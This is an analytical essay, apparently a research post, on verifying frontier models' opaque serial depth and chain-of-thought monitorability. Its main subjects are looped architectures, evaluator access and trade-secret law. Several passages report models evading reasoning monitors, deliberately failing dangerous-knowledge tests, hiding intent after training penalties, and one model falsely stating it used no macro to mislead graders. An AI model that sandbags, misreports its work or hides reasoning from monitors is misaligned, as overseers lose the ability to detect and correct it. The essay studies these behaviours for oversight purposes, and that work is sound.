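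The trend may also shift for reasons unrelated to architecture. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that no-CoT reasoning improves with some architectural changes and with lower perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next token. draganover's *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (2026) describes the link with perplexity as strong and calls for every frontier lab to publish its own figures, as OpenAI has done. Outsiders could then check whether a model's no-CoT reasoning is better than its perplexity would predict. But extra layers or loops can also lower perplexity, and when they do, this comparison would miss part of their effect.

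A company can separate these causes by training two small models on the same data, one with the new architecture and one without it. An outsider who sees only released models can't do this, because each new model combines changes to data, size, training and perhaps architecture. Redwood's comparison is therefore most useful to someone who already knows what the company changed.

### Guessing the design from outside

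Outsiders sometimes try to infer a model's architecture from how it behaves as a product. Speed is the most promising clue, because layers have to run one after another. Suppose a service writes 100 tokens a second, one per forward pass, on hardware that needs at least 50 microseconds for each layer. Each pass then takes 10 milliseconds, which allows at most 200 layers, counting repeats. But many services use a small model to guess several tokens ahead and have the large model check them together. If each pass yields four tokens, the limit rises to 800 layers. Speed could therefore rule out a model that loops hundreds of times before each token, but it could hardly distinguish one loop from three. It also gives no limit for a design that carries hidden states from token to token.

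Evaluators also can't tell from a model's speed whether it loops or has more layers. Raschka gives the example of Nanbeige4.2-3B, an open model that runs the same 22 layers twice and so behaves roughly like a model twice its size. The difference matters mainly to people who want to ban looping altogether.

**Price** is weaker evidence, since it also reflects hardware, discounts and how much profit the company wants. The **length of the reasoning text** is no better. In *万字详解GPT-6 Astra，Sebastian Raschka带你读懂循环Transformer与隐藏的思维链*, a translation published by 华尔街见闻, Raschka argues that a stronger model makes fewer mistakes and needs to write out less of its working, which is another explanation for the short chains of thought that some people took as a sign of looping in Astra. GPT-5.6 Luna uses 80% more tokens than the larger Sol to reach similar performance, and this difference isn't usually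 taken as evidence that Sol hides its reasoning.

An **interface that returns scores for candidate tokens** can reveal the size of a model's hidden state fairly precisely. The model calculates these scores by multiplying its last hidden state by a fixed table. If the hidden state contains 8,192 numbers, the lists of scores together can vary in only 8,192 independent ways, and someone who collects enough complete lists can count them. But hidden size has little influence on depth. Doubling it adds four steps per layer in Sheffield and colleagues' formula, or about 4% for the invented model with 93 steps per layer.

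The meaningless numbers raised Astra's maths score by about 12 points when testers added 500 of them, and by slightly less with 1,000. Extra tokens can lengthen the hidden chain only in a model that passes hidden states forward, so a score that kept climbing as testers added thousands of them would be a reason to suspect that Astra does this. The lack of further gain at 1,000 fits a model with a fixed depth, but it also fits a model that never learned to use the extra steps.

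### Using both kinds of evidence

A test gives a lower bound on a model's hidden reasoning, while a depth figure gives an upper bound on its consecutive steps. These bounds can be far apart. DeepSeek-V4-Pro gets most of its depth from a procedure that can't reason, so an evaluator with only the depth figure would worry too much about it. An evaluator with only test scores could worry too little about a company that uses extra loops only for its own research.

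The Astra results are a strong argument against relying on depth alone. Astra's no-CoT scores rose sharply, but if Pachocki was right, it is at most about twice as deep as a model from 2023, so regular depth reports would have shown no dramatic change. A regulator or safety team that monitored only the architecture would have missed a large increase in what the model can do without writing anything down.

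Evaluators can design better tests if they know a model's architecture. If they know that a model can loop, they can ask to test and fine-tune it at the highest loop setting to see whether the extra loops help. That would answer Greenblatt's first question about Astra, which was whether OpenAI could readily run it at much greater depth. If they know that agents share numerical memories, they can design a task that the agents can solve only by passing information through those memories.

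Tests can also cast doubt on a company's account of its design. If a company reported no change in depth but its next model did far better without written reasoning, the evaluator would have grounds to ask for the code. The improvement would not prove that the company had lied, since it might come from something innocent, such as better pre-training. METR's spring review already combined test results with companies' accounts of their designs.

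For a model that the public can already use, good tests reveal more about the present danger than a depth figure does, so a company could fairly ask evaluators to start with tests. Tests can't replace disclosure for unreleased prototypes, settings that only the company can change, or designs it has not yet trained. But an evaluator who can test a model thoroughly needs to know less about how it works. The evaluator could choose the right tests knowing only whether anything loops, how far the loops can go, and what passes between steps besides text. The company could keep most of its other engineering details private.

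## What a verified depth figure says about monitorability

Suppose an evaluator has examined a model's design and confirmed that its opaque serial depth is low. This is good news for safety only if low depth makes a model easier to monitor. Redwood Research argues that it does, roughly as follows:

1. A low-depth model can take only a limited number of consecutive reasoning steps without writing anything down.
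2. Many of the worst things a model could do, such as secretly running copies of itself inside the company, take a long chain of reasoning.
3. A low-depth model that plans such a thing must therefore put much of its reasoning into the chain of thought.
4. A monitor that reads the chain of thought can understand the plan and raise an alarm.

An evaluator who verifies a depth figure has confirmed only a limit on how many steps the model can reason through without writing them down. Schulz's (2025) roadmap for safety cases based on chain-of-thought monitoring similarly separates unwritten reasoning from monitoring. A developer would have to show that its model has no dangerous abilities when it can't write out its reasoning, and that a monitor would detect any that writing makes possible. A depth figure is some evidence about the first claim but has no bearing on the second.

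### Does low depth force a plan into the open?

Depth limits how many steps a model can take in a row, but not how much it can do in each step. Redwood mentions a 2024 technique that trains a model to do several steps of its written reasoning in one forward pass. The model then writes less of its reasoning and does more of it internally, at the same depth. Better pre-training seems to have a similar effect without anyone intending it, which may be why Astra can do so much more than its predecessors without writing, even if Pachocki is right about its modest depth. A low depth figure therefore shows that hidden reasoning is limited, but not how much it could still grow within that limit.

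Redwood thinks that serious plots need long reasoning because a model can consider many strategies in parallel but eventually has to develop one of them and revise it. This is plausible for a scheme that unfolds over weeks but less so for simpler misbehaviour, and two of OpenAI's tests of Astra show the difference.

In one test, Astra had to solve a hard maths problem during an unrelated programming task and hide the answer in its code. OpenAI chose problems that take Astra between 1,000 and 32,000 tokens to solve, so that it would need its chain of thought. Astra solved them, but a monitor with access to its reasoning and actions caught it every time. Detection was easier because OpenAI had told the monitor to look for irrelevant maths, but the result is still what we would expect if Redwood's argument is right.

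In the other test, OpenAI told Astra to break into a decoy storage system. A monitor that read only the chain of thought caught every successful attack when Astra hadn't been told about monitoring. When OpenAI merely mentioned the monitor, Astra wrote much less and the monitor missed many more attacks. Some successful attacks at the highest reasoning settings contained no written reasoning, so Astra evidently didn't need to write out a plan even for an act as serious as breaking into a computer system.

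Deliberately failing a test takes even less planning. When OpenAI told Astra to fail multiple-choice questions about dangerous knowledge and avoid detection, a monitor reading its chain of thought flagged fewer than 11% of the answers it deliberately got wrong. The same monitor flagged nearly all of Sol's.

An agent may need a long chain of thought to carry out a harmful plan and still write nothing incriminating in it. Suppose an agent wants to weaken the security of a program it is repairing. It has to understand how the program works, so it writes pages about which file calls which and when the tests run. An honest agent would write the same pages. The only harmful step may be choosing which check to leave out, and the agent could do that in a single forward pass. OpenAI's inference that Astra can evade monitors mainly on tasks that need little reasoning therefore holds only if the incriminating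 part of a harder task is too long to do without writing it down.

The monitor also has to be able to read the text, and a depth figure wouldn't show whether it can. AISI found that people can generally understand Astra's raw reasoning, but it is more compressed than Sol's and contains more phrases with unclear meaning. AISI also had preliminary evidence that Astra's reasoning becomes harder to read in the later turns of a long task. Outsiders often get only summaries of the reasoning, and up to 80% of these were missing when AISI ran long simulated cyberattacks through OpenAI's API, the interface that lets outside software use the model.

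Monitors can also watch a model's actions, which helps regardless of depth. A monitor with access to both reasoning and actions caught every attack on the decoy system. But The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes a system card passage reporting that monitoring both works significantly less well on Astra than on Sol at most output lengths.

### Training can change monitorability while depth stays the same

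*Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker et al., 2025) describes an experiment in which OpenAI researchers penalized a model during training when its written reasoning showed that it meant to cheat. The model learned to hide its intent and kept cheating. Anyone who only read its reasoning would have thought the penalty had worked. Baker and colleagues recommend against strong training pressure on the chain of thought.

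The penalty changed the model's weights but not its number of layers, so an evaluator who calculated its depth before and after the run would have got the same number. To detect such a penalty, the evaluator would have to test the model or ask how the company trained it. Asking may not be enough, because a company can apply this kind of pressure without meaning to. Alex Mallen and Ryan Greenblatt reported on Redwood's blog in April that Anthropic had repeatedly trained against the chain of thought by accident.

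Low depth should still limit the damage from these training pressures, because a model that needs to write to solve hard problems can't stop writing without getting worse at them. A model that can reason at length in hidden states could move its incriminating reasoning there and lose little performance. Redwood therefore expects the same pressures to do much more harm in high-depth models, and suspects that researchers will find it easier to keep reasoning legible if depth stays low. Redwood has no experiment to back this up, but the mechanism makes sense. Low depth offers less protection against cheating that is simple enough to do without written reasoning.

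### Why Astra became harder to monitor

OpenAI and Redwood disagree about how much Astra's architecture contributed to its lower monitorability. Tomek Korbak, who has been investigating the cause at OpenAI, attributes the decline to the model's greater intelligence rather than to "architecture changes", as Gizmodo reported. He also rules out direct training pressure on the chain of thought. According to Korbak, Astra's control over its reasoning grew during reinforcement learning, which had not happened with earlier models. Across a few generations of models, this control also closely tracks what the models can do without written reasoning.

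Another possible cause, according to Pachocki, is that models now mix their reasoning with messages to people, other AIs and software tools. OpenAI has to supervise many of these messages, which blurs the line between the text it trains and the text it tries to leave alone.

Redwood says it is unclear why Astra is less monitorable than Sol, but thinks the public evidence is consistent with greater depth being a significant factor. Pachocki compared Astra's depth with GPT-4's, not Sol's. Redwood thinks OpenAI's best models before Astra may have been about as deep as GPT-4 or somewhat shallower, in which case Astra could be two or three times as deep as they were. At the 22% a year Redwood projects for ordinary models, that would be roughly three and a half to five and a half years of growth at once. Pachocki's statement is also consistent with no difference in depth between Astra and Sol or,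 if it covered Sol as well, with a fourfold difference, in which Sol has half of GPT-4's depth and Astra has twice.

"Consistent with" is a weak claim, and Redwood doesn't present it as a stronger one. But OpenAI's distinction between intelligence and architecture is also less clear than it sounds, because companies add depth to make models more capable. If looping made Astra smarter, and smarter models are harder to monitor, then both the architecture and the greater intelligence caused the decline.

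Several kinds of evidence would help to separate the two:

- **The depths of Sol and Astra, counted in the same way.** If they are nearly equal, extra depth can't explain the decline. An evaluator with both designs could find this out in a few hours.
- **Astra with fewer loops, if it has any.** If it became much easier to monitor and kept most of its general ability, depth would be the likely cause. If it got worse at everything, the test would show little.
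- **Models of equal ability.** OpenAI has since released two other GPT-6 models, Sol and Luna. If either is about as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol but harder to monitor, something besides intelligence must be involved.
- **Small models trained with and without the extra depth.** Both would need the same data and the same reinforcement learning.

The last comparison would also test Korbak's best evidence. A model's layers normally stay fixed during reinforcement learning, so if Astra's control over its reasoning grew during that stage, the training must have contributed. But the same kind of training did not have this effect on earlier models, so something made Astra respond differently. Extra depth is one possible cause.

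Based on public evidence, greater ability probably explains a good part of the decline in monitorability, but outsiders can't tell whether depth explains any of the rest. If depth is a major cause, OpenAI could recover some monitorability by building shallower models, at some loss in performance. If greater ability is the only cause, companies could keep depth constant for years and publish reassuring depth figures while their models became steadily harder to monitor.

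### A deep model that people could still follow

A high depth figure also doesn't prove that a model is unreadable. DiffusionGemma, Google's text diffusion model, has 28.6 times the depth of the matching Gemma 4 model if the lists of numbers it passes between revisions count as unreadable. Engels and colleagues ran both models through the monitorability tests that OpenAI's researchers had released and found them about equally easy to monitor, even though DiffusionGemma's chains of thought were shorter, which usually makes a model harder to monitor.

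One reason is that DiffusionGemma's hidden channel stays close to words, since each list is a blend of candidate tokens. Another is that the model revises only 256 tokens at a time, then finalizes that block and starts the next. Over a long answer, it therefore works from block to block much as an ordinary model works from token to token. The tests covered answers many blocks long, and Engels and colleagues acknowledge that they could have missed a loss of monitorability within a single block.

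Within a block, the model can write text out of order and revise what it wrote earlier. The researchers asked it how many square numbers lie between 400 and 800, and told it to give its answer before its reasoning. It first put 9, worked out the reasoning further along, and then went back and changed the answer to 8. Someone who read only the final text would think the model had the right answer from the start. At one point it also held two versions of the same passage, one with a two-digit answer and one with a single digit. When it wrote code, it tended to settle the main logic before filling in the variables and comments that come earlier in the program.

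A monitor could follow much of this by reading the most likely tokens at every revision, though its prompts would become much longer and more expensive. The researchers warn that the transparency may come from the way Google trained this model. They think a large amount of reinforcement learning that rewards only results could make the hidden channel significantly more opaque. Evaluators who find a high depth figure should therefore test whether people can read the channel, and repeat the test after further training.

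### Translating hidden states into words

Most hidden states are not simple mixtures of words, but researchers have had some success translating them into text. At Anthropic, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained pairs of language models to do this. One model receives a hidden state, h, and describes it in ordinary text. The other receives only that text and tries to rebuild the hidden state. Nobody knows what a hidden state means, so the researchers judge a description by how accurately the hidden state can be rebuilt from it. Training minimizes the average of ‖h − ĥ‖², where ĥ is the rebuilt version. The trained pairs captured 60–80% of the variation in the hidden states.

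The descriptions can reveal things that a model doesn't write. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for signs that Claude Opus 4.6 suspected it was being tested. They found such signs in more than 5% of transcripts on ten of sixteen evaluations, and on seven of those ten the model never wrote that it suspected this. In 50 transcripts of ordinary coding work, they found two cases, both in conversations about designing evaluations. Claude Mythos Preview used a macro although its instructions forbade this, and added a line to its program stating that it had used none. The descriptions suggested that it meant the line to mislead whoever graded the work, but its written output contained none of this reasoning.

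The researchers checked some of the descriptions by editing them. Opus 4.6 was about to end a couplet with "rabbit", and the description of its hidden state mentioned this. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description and edited related words. They then converted the original and edited descriptions back into hidden states and pushed the model in the direction of the difference. The rhyme changed as intended about half the time, which is decent evidence that the descriptions capture something the model uses.

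But the method sometimes invents details. A description may name a book that the text never mentions, though the general theme is usually right. The researchers can check claims about the text a model is reading, but they can't check claims about the model's beliefs in the same way. They trust a claim more if it recurs over several neighbouring tokens. The choice of layer also affects what the method finds. When the researchers planted a hidden motive in a model, a translator trained at one layer found signs of it, but one trained at a later layer missed it.

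The volume of text is another obstacle. Each hidden state takes about 500 tokens to describe, so describing every token of a 10,000-token transcript would produce about five million tokens. The researchers consider it impractical to cover longer transcripts in full, but they can miss things if they read only a sample. On one test, in which a model could blackmail an engineer, they sampled 50 tokens from each response and detected suspicion less often than the model openly expressed it.

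A description also covers only one moment of the calculation. It can't show how a model reached its conclusion, which is what someone investigating a long hidden plan would most want to know. The Claude models in these experiments write out their long reasoning, and Redwood expects models that reason at length in hidden states to be harder to translate, because they could develop less human ways of thinking, such as following several lines of thought at once. For now, the method is useful to auditors who already have a suspicious transcript, but it can't replace a readable chain of thought.

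### Is readable reasoning worth protecting?

Some people inside the AI companies think that readable reasoning, which depth figures protect, won't last. During the argument over Astra, Joshua Achiam of OpenAI wrote that reading chains of thought was bound to prove too fragile to rely on as a long-term safeguard. He thought that efforts to preserve it had been worthwhile, but he opposed making readable reasoning a principle and considered it a serious strategic mistake to coordinate the whole field around such a brittle technique. An OpenAI employee who posts as roon agreed, and predicted that within a year, monitors that read models' internal states would be at least as good as monitors that read their reasoning.

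Neel Nanda, who studies models' internals at Google DeepMind, disagreed strongly. He called the chain of thought "our best current tool for safety & interpretability" and said that losing it would be a major tragedy. Greenblatt did not expect strong, working methods for reading internals within a year. He pointed out that such methods might overtake chain-of-thought monitoring only because the monitoring had lost nearly all its value, which would be little comfort. Yo Shavit of the OpenAI Foundation added that a tool's eventual failure is a poor reason to break it early when nobody has a replacement.

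Both sides expect readable reasoning to become less reliable. They disagree about how soon something better will arrive, and about whether defending the chain of thought would distract from building it. Achiam is right that a company would be foolish to rely entirely on text that its models are learning to control, and Astra's results strengthen his case. But the work on natural language autoencoders suggests that the alternatives are still some way from replacing the chain of thought, and the year roon gives is a short time to close that gap.

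Depth may still matter if Achiam is right. If Redwood is right that deep latent reasoning is harder to translate, low depth would help the methods Achiam wants to rely on as well as the ones he distrusts. Someone who expects chains of thought to become useless could therefore still want to know whether a company was about to make its models' internal states harder to understand.

How much an evaluator can conclude depends on the size of the depth figure. Redwood sorts designs by how much they increase depth but sets no numerical limits, so the ranges below are rough. The ranges use Redwood's counting method, under which every open model that reasons in text has a depth of 17,000 or less.

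| Verified depth | Typical designs | What one can conclude | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low (up to about 17,000) | Ordinary transformers; diffusion models that pass on only tokens | The model can't carry out a very long chain of reasoning without passing through text | Whether the text is legible and honest, and whether a given harm needs long reasoning |
| Moderate (up to a few times that) | Models with a few loops; some models that keep a running summary of the text | Hidden reasoning still has a firm limit, but harder plans may fit under it | How much the extra depth helps the model, and how easily the company could add more |
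| High (tens of times that or more) | Coconut; full-bandwidth transformers; diffusion models that pass on hidden states | The design doesn't force long reasoning into text | Whether people can read the hidden channel, and whether the model still writes out its reasoning anyway |

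## Trade secrets, copying by rivals and leaks

A company might accept that a depth figure would be useful but still refuse to let anyone check it, because its design gives it an advantage over competitors and any outsider who sees the design could leak it.

### What companies publish and what the law protects

Several leading companies reveal very little about their models' designs. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scored 13 developers on what they made public. Amazon, Google, Midjourney, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI got no points for information about the model itself, a category that includes its size, components and architecture. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) reports that the average score across all topics fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to about 40. Part of the fall may be due to stricter questions, since the researchers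 replaced or rewrote most of them. A company that scored zero may still have disclosed some details, because the question about basic properties gives a point only to companies that disclose all of them.

Companies that release their weights can't keep the architecture secret, because anyone who downloads the model can see how its layers fit together. That access let Sheffield and colleagues trace most of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's depth to one small procedure. Some of OpenAI's strongest Chinese competitors therefore publish details that OpenAI considers too valuable to release. This weakens the claim that no serious company could survive disclosure, though a company that is behind has less to lose by publishing than the leader does.

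The leading companies' trade secrets are probably worth a lot. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) cites an estimate that better algorithms, including better architectures, halve the computing power needed for a given performance about every eight months. At that rate, a design that needs 30% less computing power is equivalent to about four months of the field's progress. A company that spends billions of dollars on computing has good reason to protect a lead of that size.

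An AI company can share a secret without losing trade secret protection. In the United States, the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 protects information that is valuable because competitors don't know it and can't readily work it out, provided that the owner takes "reasonable measures" to keep it secret. The European Union's 2016 directive on trade secrets applies much the same test. Owners routinely share secrets with employees and suppliers who have agreed to keep them. But sharing them with people who have no such duty destroys the owner's property right, as the US Supreme Court said in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), a case about pesticide data that Monsanto had given to a federal regulator.

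A company that wants to show its design to METR should get a signed confidentiality agreement first, limit who can read the material, and check that METR can store it safely. If it does this, it keeps its trade secret rights even though METR has seen the design.

A better argument is that legal rights are a poor substitute for secrecy. If an evaluator leaked a design, the company could sue, but a nonprofit could not pay what the design was worth. The company could also sue a rival that knowingly used the leaked information, but it would have to prove that the rival's looped model came from the leak and not from published research on looping, which would be hard. The law also allows competitors to discover a secret independently or work it out from public information, for example by deducing a model's layer count from a published depth figure.

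The Act complicates Redwood Research's plan too. It protects people who reveal a trade secret in confidence to a US government official or a lawyer in order to report a suspected crime or other violation of law. METR and the UK AI Security Institute are neither US officials nor lawyers, and building a very deep model isn't illegal. An employee who told METR about an unlisted prototype could therefore face a lawsuit. The whistleblowing channel would work only if the company promised in writing not to enforce its confidentiality agreements against people who use it.

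### Achiam's argument about diffusion

During the dispute over Astra, Joshua Achiam of OpenAI made the broader objection that publicly revealing methods for training or running frontier models should be understood to "accelerate frontier capability diffusion", meaning that more developers would reach the frontier sooner. He wanted intense debate before any such disclosure, and thought disclosure was justified only if the public interest was extraordinary. His objection concerns safety as well as profit, because a developer that copies a powerful method may be less careful with it than the company that invented it.

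The objection applies even to looping, which researchers have studied in public since 2023, because a company can know how to build a looped model without knowing whether it is worth the enormous cost. According to the AI-written survey in *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?*, a long-standing finding was that, for the same computing power, a model gains more from extra parameters than from extra loops. The survey cites no direct test of whether more loops would help at frontier scale. If an evaluator confirmed that a leading company's best model ran ten loops, every rival would have a strong hint that they do help, without paying for the experiment.

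A rival could benefit considerably from knowing how much looping, or running the same layers more than once, improves a model. The same post quotes a comment about a paper in which running a block of layers twice made a model perform as though it had 1.38 times as many parameters. If this held at larger scales, a model with 7.25 trillion parameters could match an ordinary one with 10 trillion. Another commenter thought that looping mainly saves memory.

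Achiam was responding to a news report and objecting to public disclosure. His argument is weak against a confidential review, because rivals learn nothing from a design that the evaluator keeps secret. It applies only to details that might leak or that the evaluator publishes.

Publishing the figure for an ordinary model would spread very little capability, because it would show only that the company builds models about as deep as everyone else's. An unusually high figure would reveal much more, but it would also be the one the public most needed to know, so publishing it might pass even Achiam's demanding test.

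This objection applies most strongly to Redwood's proposal that companies reveal roughly how much they invest in riskier architectures, more so than to the depth figure. If a company reported that it had moved a fifth of its research computing to latent reasoning, its competitors would learn where it expected the next big gains before it had a finished model. An evaluator could receive these figures privately and publish only a general statement, such as whether the investment was growing.

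### Evaluators who know several companies' designs

An evaluator that reviews all the leading companies would be able to compare their designs, which no single company can do. METR has already received some non-public information about models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. If it collected full architecture descriptions, a foreign intelligence service could get all four companies' designs by breaking into one nonprofit. Tlaie and Farrell warn about theft by insiders and state hackers, and recommend combining technical, physical and legal safeguards because none is enough alone.

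The simplest defence against hackers is for the evaluator not to keep the designs. Its staff can read them on the company's computers and leave with only the depth figure and a few agreed conclusions. Hackers who broke into the evaluator's systems would then find little more than it planned to publish.

People are harder to secure because they change jobs. Kevin Klyman, a lead author on the transparency index, joined Google in October 2025, after he and his colleagues had scored the company. Wan and colleagues disclosed the move and said that the scores were final before it, that Klyman took no further part, and that another author independently reviewed his contributions. This was a sensible way to deal with possible bias, but it would not protect secrets, because an evaluator hired by one company would still remember a competitor's layer count.

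Staff moves between evaluators also matter. Ryan Greenblatt, who helped write Redwood's depth measure, has since joined METR. Few people can do this work, so the same small group is likely to see many companies' designs over the years.

Companies already accept a similar risk with their own engineers, who know far more about the models than any evaluator would and often move to rivals. The person who told The Information about Astra was probably an insider. Two or three reviewers would only slightly increase the number of people who could leak a design. But a reviewer might know four companies' current secrets at once, while an engineer usually knows only one company's.

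Reviewers could also reveal a trade secret by accident. Suppose one company has found an unusual way to share cache space between loops. If a reviewer who has seen it asks a second company whether it does the same, the second company can infer that somebody probably does. Evaluators can reduce this risk by sending every company the same written questions and assigning different reviewers to each company. Separate reviewers are less likely to notice that two companies have counted depth differently, so someone who hasn't seen the designs would have to compare the counting methods.

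Evaluators' loyalties are also divided because, as Bucknall and colleagues point out, reviews are voluntary, so a company that dislikes an evaluator's terms can decline to take part. An evaluator that wants to be invited back may be too lenient. This is a reason to doubt a reassuring finding, but it doesn't justify a company withholding its design.

### What a rival could learn from one number

Even without a leak, the published figure could reveal part of the design. How much it reveals depends almost entirely on how precise the figure is.

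The invented model from earlier has 100 layers, a hidden size of 16,384, a context length of 1,048,576 tokens and an NLS depth of 9,300. A rival would know the context length because companies usually advertise it. At that length, each layer in Sheffield and colleagues' formula contributes 85, 89, 93 or 97 steps for hidden sizes of about 4,000, 8,000, 16,000 or 32,000. The rival divides 9,300 by each of these step counts and gets 109.4, 104.5, 100 and 95.9. A model must have a whole number of layers, so the rival can conclude that this one has 100 layers and a hidden size of about 16,000.

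The formula is approximate, and real models often mix several kinds of layers, which would leave more possible architectures. Still, a rival could use the published counting method to search through them by computer. Publishing an exact depth figure would therefore disclose part of the architecture, and companies are right to resist doing so.

Rounding hides most of this. The table shows what a rival could infer about the same model if it guessed that the hidden size was between 8,192 and 32,768. The open-weight comparison model is also invented and has a depth of 7,500.

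| What the company publishes | What a rival can infer |
|---|---|
| Exactly 9,300 | 100 layers, and the approximate hidden size |
| About 1.2 times the open model's depth | 89 to 105 layers |
| Between 8,000 and 12,000 | 83 to 134 layers |
| Within a factor of two of the open model's depth | 39 to 168 layers |

Reporting a model's depth as a multiple of an open model's depth does not by itself keep the figure secret. Anyone can calculate the open model's depth and multiply, so if that depth is 7,500 and the multiple is 1.24, the company's figure is exactly 9,300. The multiple even helps rivals, because it removes some of the uncertainty about how the company counted. A company that wants secrecy has to round the multiple.

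None of these figures shows whether the model loops, since 50 layers run twice are as deep as 100 run once. The guess that Astra runs three or four loops relied on both Pachocki's ratio and the leak that Astra loops. The ratio alone would also fit a model that doesn't loop.

A series of reports would reveal more than a single one. If the depth of the company's models rose from 9,300 to 18,600 between two reports, competitors would suspect looping, because depth in ordinary models grows by only about a fifth each year. Rounding the figures to the nearest thousand would not hide the increase.

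Yes-or-no answers can reveal more than numbers. An evaluator might agree to publish only good news, such as a statement that a company's models don't loop. If it published this about three companies and said nothing about the fourth, readers would infer that the fourth company's models do loop. The evaluator can avoid this by making a joint statement about all the companies reviewed, as METR did when it found that none of four companies' best models could reason at length without a chain of thought. But if one company's model later fails the test, the evaluator has to drop the statement or reveal that one of the companies no longer passes.

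### Protections that suit weights better than designs

Bucknall and colleagues use sets to describe when secrecy and inspection conflict. P_M is the information a model's owner wants to keep private, and R_E is the information an evaluator needs. If these sets overlap (P_M ∩ R_E ≠ ∅), there is a privacy problem. Evaluators also have information they want to keep private, P_E, and owners may want information from evaluators, R_M. If those sets overlap as well (P_E ∩ R_M ≠ ∅), the problem is mutual.

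In most AI evaluations, the evaluator wants to hide its test questions so that the company can't train on them, but the company wants to watch what the evaluator does with its model. Bucknall and colleagues argue that current practice mostly neglects the evaluator's need for secrecy, because tests usually run through an interface that the company operates, so the company could record the questions.

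A depth check is easier because the evaluator has little to hide. The counting method is public, and knowing it in advance doesn't help a company make a deep model shallow. The evaluator would need to protect only the names of whistleblowers and, if it inspects models at random, which models it has chosen until the visit. If the evaluator also brings private test questions to measure hidden reasoning, both sides again have substantial secrets to protect.

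The company's secrets are harder to protect. Nobody could memorize a frontier model's weights, which fill many large storage devices, but the most valuable facts about its design may fit in a sentence, for example, that it has 60 layers, loops the middle 40 three times, and passes only text between steps. Having evaluators read the details on the company's premises stops them from taking files away, but they will still remember what they read.

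**Secure computing environments** have the same weakness. A secure enclave is a protected part of a processor that can run a calculation without letting the machine's operator or other users see inside. Bucknall and colleagues describe an early trial in which an enclave let an evaluator test a model without seeing its weights. But the system required the evaluator to see the model's architecture, so the trial did not protect details such as layers and loops that a company might want to keep secret.

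A zero-knowledge proof might do better. It is a cryptographic method for proving a statement without revealing anything else. A company could commit to a fixed description of its model and prove that the description gives a depth below 10,000, without showing the description to anyone. The depth calculation is a promising candidate for such a proof because it is small. Brown-Cohen and colleagues needed to handle only about 75 kinds of operation to run their program on Gemma 3. However, the proof would show only that the company had calculated the depth correctly, so the evaluator would still need a way to confirm that the description matched the model in use.

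**Redaction** keeps details from the public but not from the evaluator. Redwood would let companies remove intellectual property from their published counting methods, but the gaps could help rivals. If a company described how it counted every component except one kind of layer, its rivals would know where to look for the new idea. It would be safer to publish a standard method that covers many designs, including some that the company doesn't use.

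**Limits on job moves** could keep reviewers from taking what they remember to a competitor, but they are hard to enforce where they matter most. California, home to several of the leading AI companies, generally doesn't enforce agreements that stop people from joining a competitor. The Defend Trade Secrets Act lets courts restrain a former reviewer only on evidence that they threaten to misuse a secret, not because of what they know. If the companies agreed not to hire one another's reviewers, they might break competition law. British courts do enforce agreements not to join a competitor if the terms are reasonable, so a body such as the UK AI Security Institute could more easily impose a waiting period on its reviewers.

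A **neutral intermediary** could see the design and pass only the agreed conclusions to METR or the public. Bucknall and colleagues think this could work without any new technology but might be politically difficult, because companies would have to give up some control. The intermediary's staff would still know the whole design, but they could be a very small group, with better security than most evaluators can afford and no plans to work for an AI company.

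### Two earlier reviews of secret code

Other industries have had to let outsiders inspect valuable software. Tlaie and Farrell cite the European Union's Digital Services Act, under which auditors of the largest online platforms can access source code. Two older cases show more clearly what such reviews can do.

In 2010, the Chinese company Huawei opened a centre in Banbury, England, to examine the software in equipment it sold to British telephone networks. Huawei paid for the centre and employed its staff, who had British security clearance. From 2014, a board led by a senior official from GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, oversaw their work.

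The reviewers still criticised Huawei under this arrangement. In 2019, the board reported that the centre had found several hundred vulnerabilities and other problems in the previous year. One product contained 70 full copies of four different versions of OpenSSL, a common encryption library, which made the product very hard to keep secure. The board said it could give only limited assurance that Britain could manage the risks in the long term. It published these findings without publishing Huawei's code. Huawei kept supplying the code for years, which suggests that it trusted the centre to protect it.

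Yet the reviewers struggled to confirm that the source code they read was the code running in the networks, because Huawei's build process wasn't reliably repeatable. They also couldn't make Huawei fix its working methods quickly. Britain decided in 2020 to remove Huawei from its 5G networks after American sanctions cut the company off from many of its usual chips. Code review couldn't have answered the questions the sanctions raised about Huawei's future equipment.

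The second case concerned the Alcotest, a device that police in New Jersey used to measure the alcohol in drivers' breath. Defendants argued that they could not challenge its results without seeing its code, and the state's Supreme Court arranged a review. One firm examined the code on behalf of the manufacturer, Dräger, and another on behalf of the defendants. They found a fault that could make the device report a wrong result when a test needed a third breath sample. In *State v. Chun* (2008), the court ordered the fault corrected but ruled that the device was generally reliable.

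The review found an error that had been hidden from defendants because Dräger kept its code secret. The two sides' experts still disagreed because they judged the same code by different standards. The defendants' experts thought it was too badly written to trust, while the manufacturer's experts thought it worked. A depth check should lead to less disagreement, since two reviewers who use the same counting method ought to get similar figures, though they could still disagree about whether the depth was acceptable.

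Neither case fully resolves the worry about rivals. Huawei's reviewers worked only on Huawei's products, and the firms in New Jersey examined one device. An AI evaluator would work with direct competitors, whose designs change every few months. Both cases do show, however, that outsiders can read secret code for a long time and publish harsh conclusions about it without publishing the code.

### The secrets that remain exposed

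For a model of ordinary depth, the protections are good enough. Competitors would learn little from a rounded figure that they couldn't guess, and a reviewer would see a design probably similar to those other companies had already published. There would still be some risk of a leak, but it would add little to the risk the company already faces from its own staff.

The objection about copying is much stronger for a company with an unusual prototype. Suppose one of its internal models reasons in hidden states for 1,000 steps and has a depth of 9.3 million. The company could round this to the nearest million, or report only that the depth was more than ten times that of any open model. Rivals would learn from either statement that somebody had made long latent reasoning work in a near-frontier model. This is the most valuable fact about the design, and the reports exist to reveal it, so no redaction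 could hide it from rivals without defeating the purpose of the reports.

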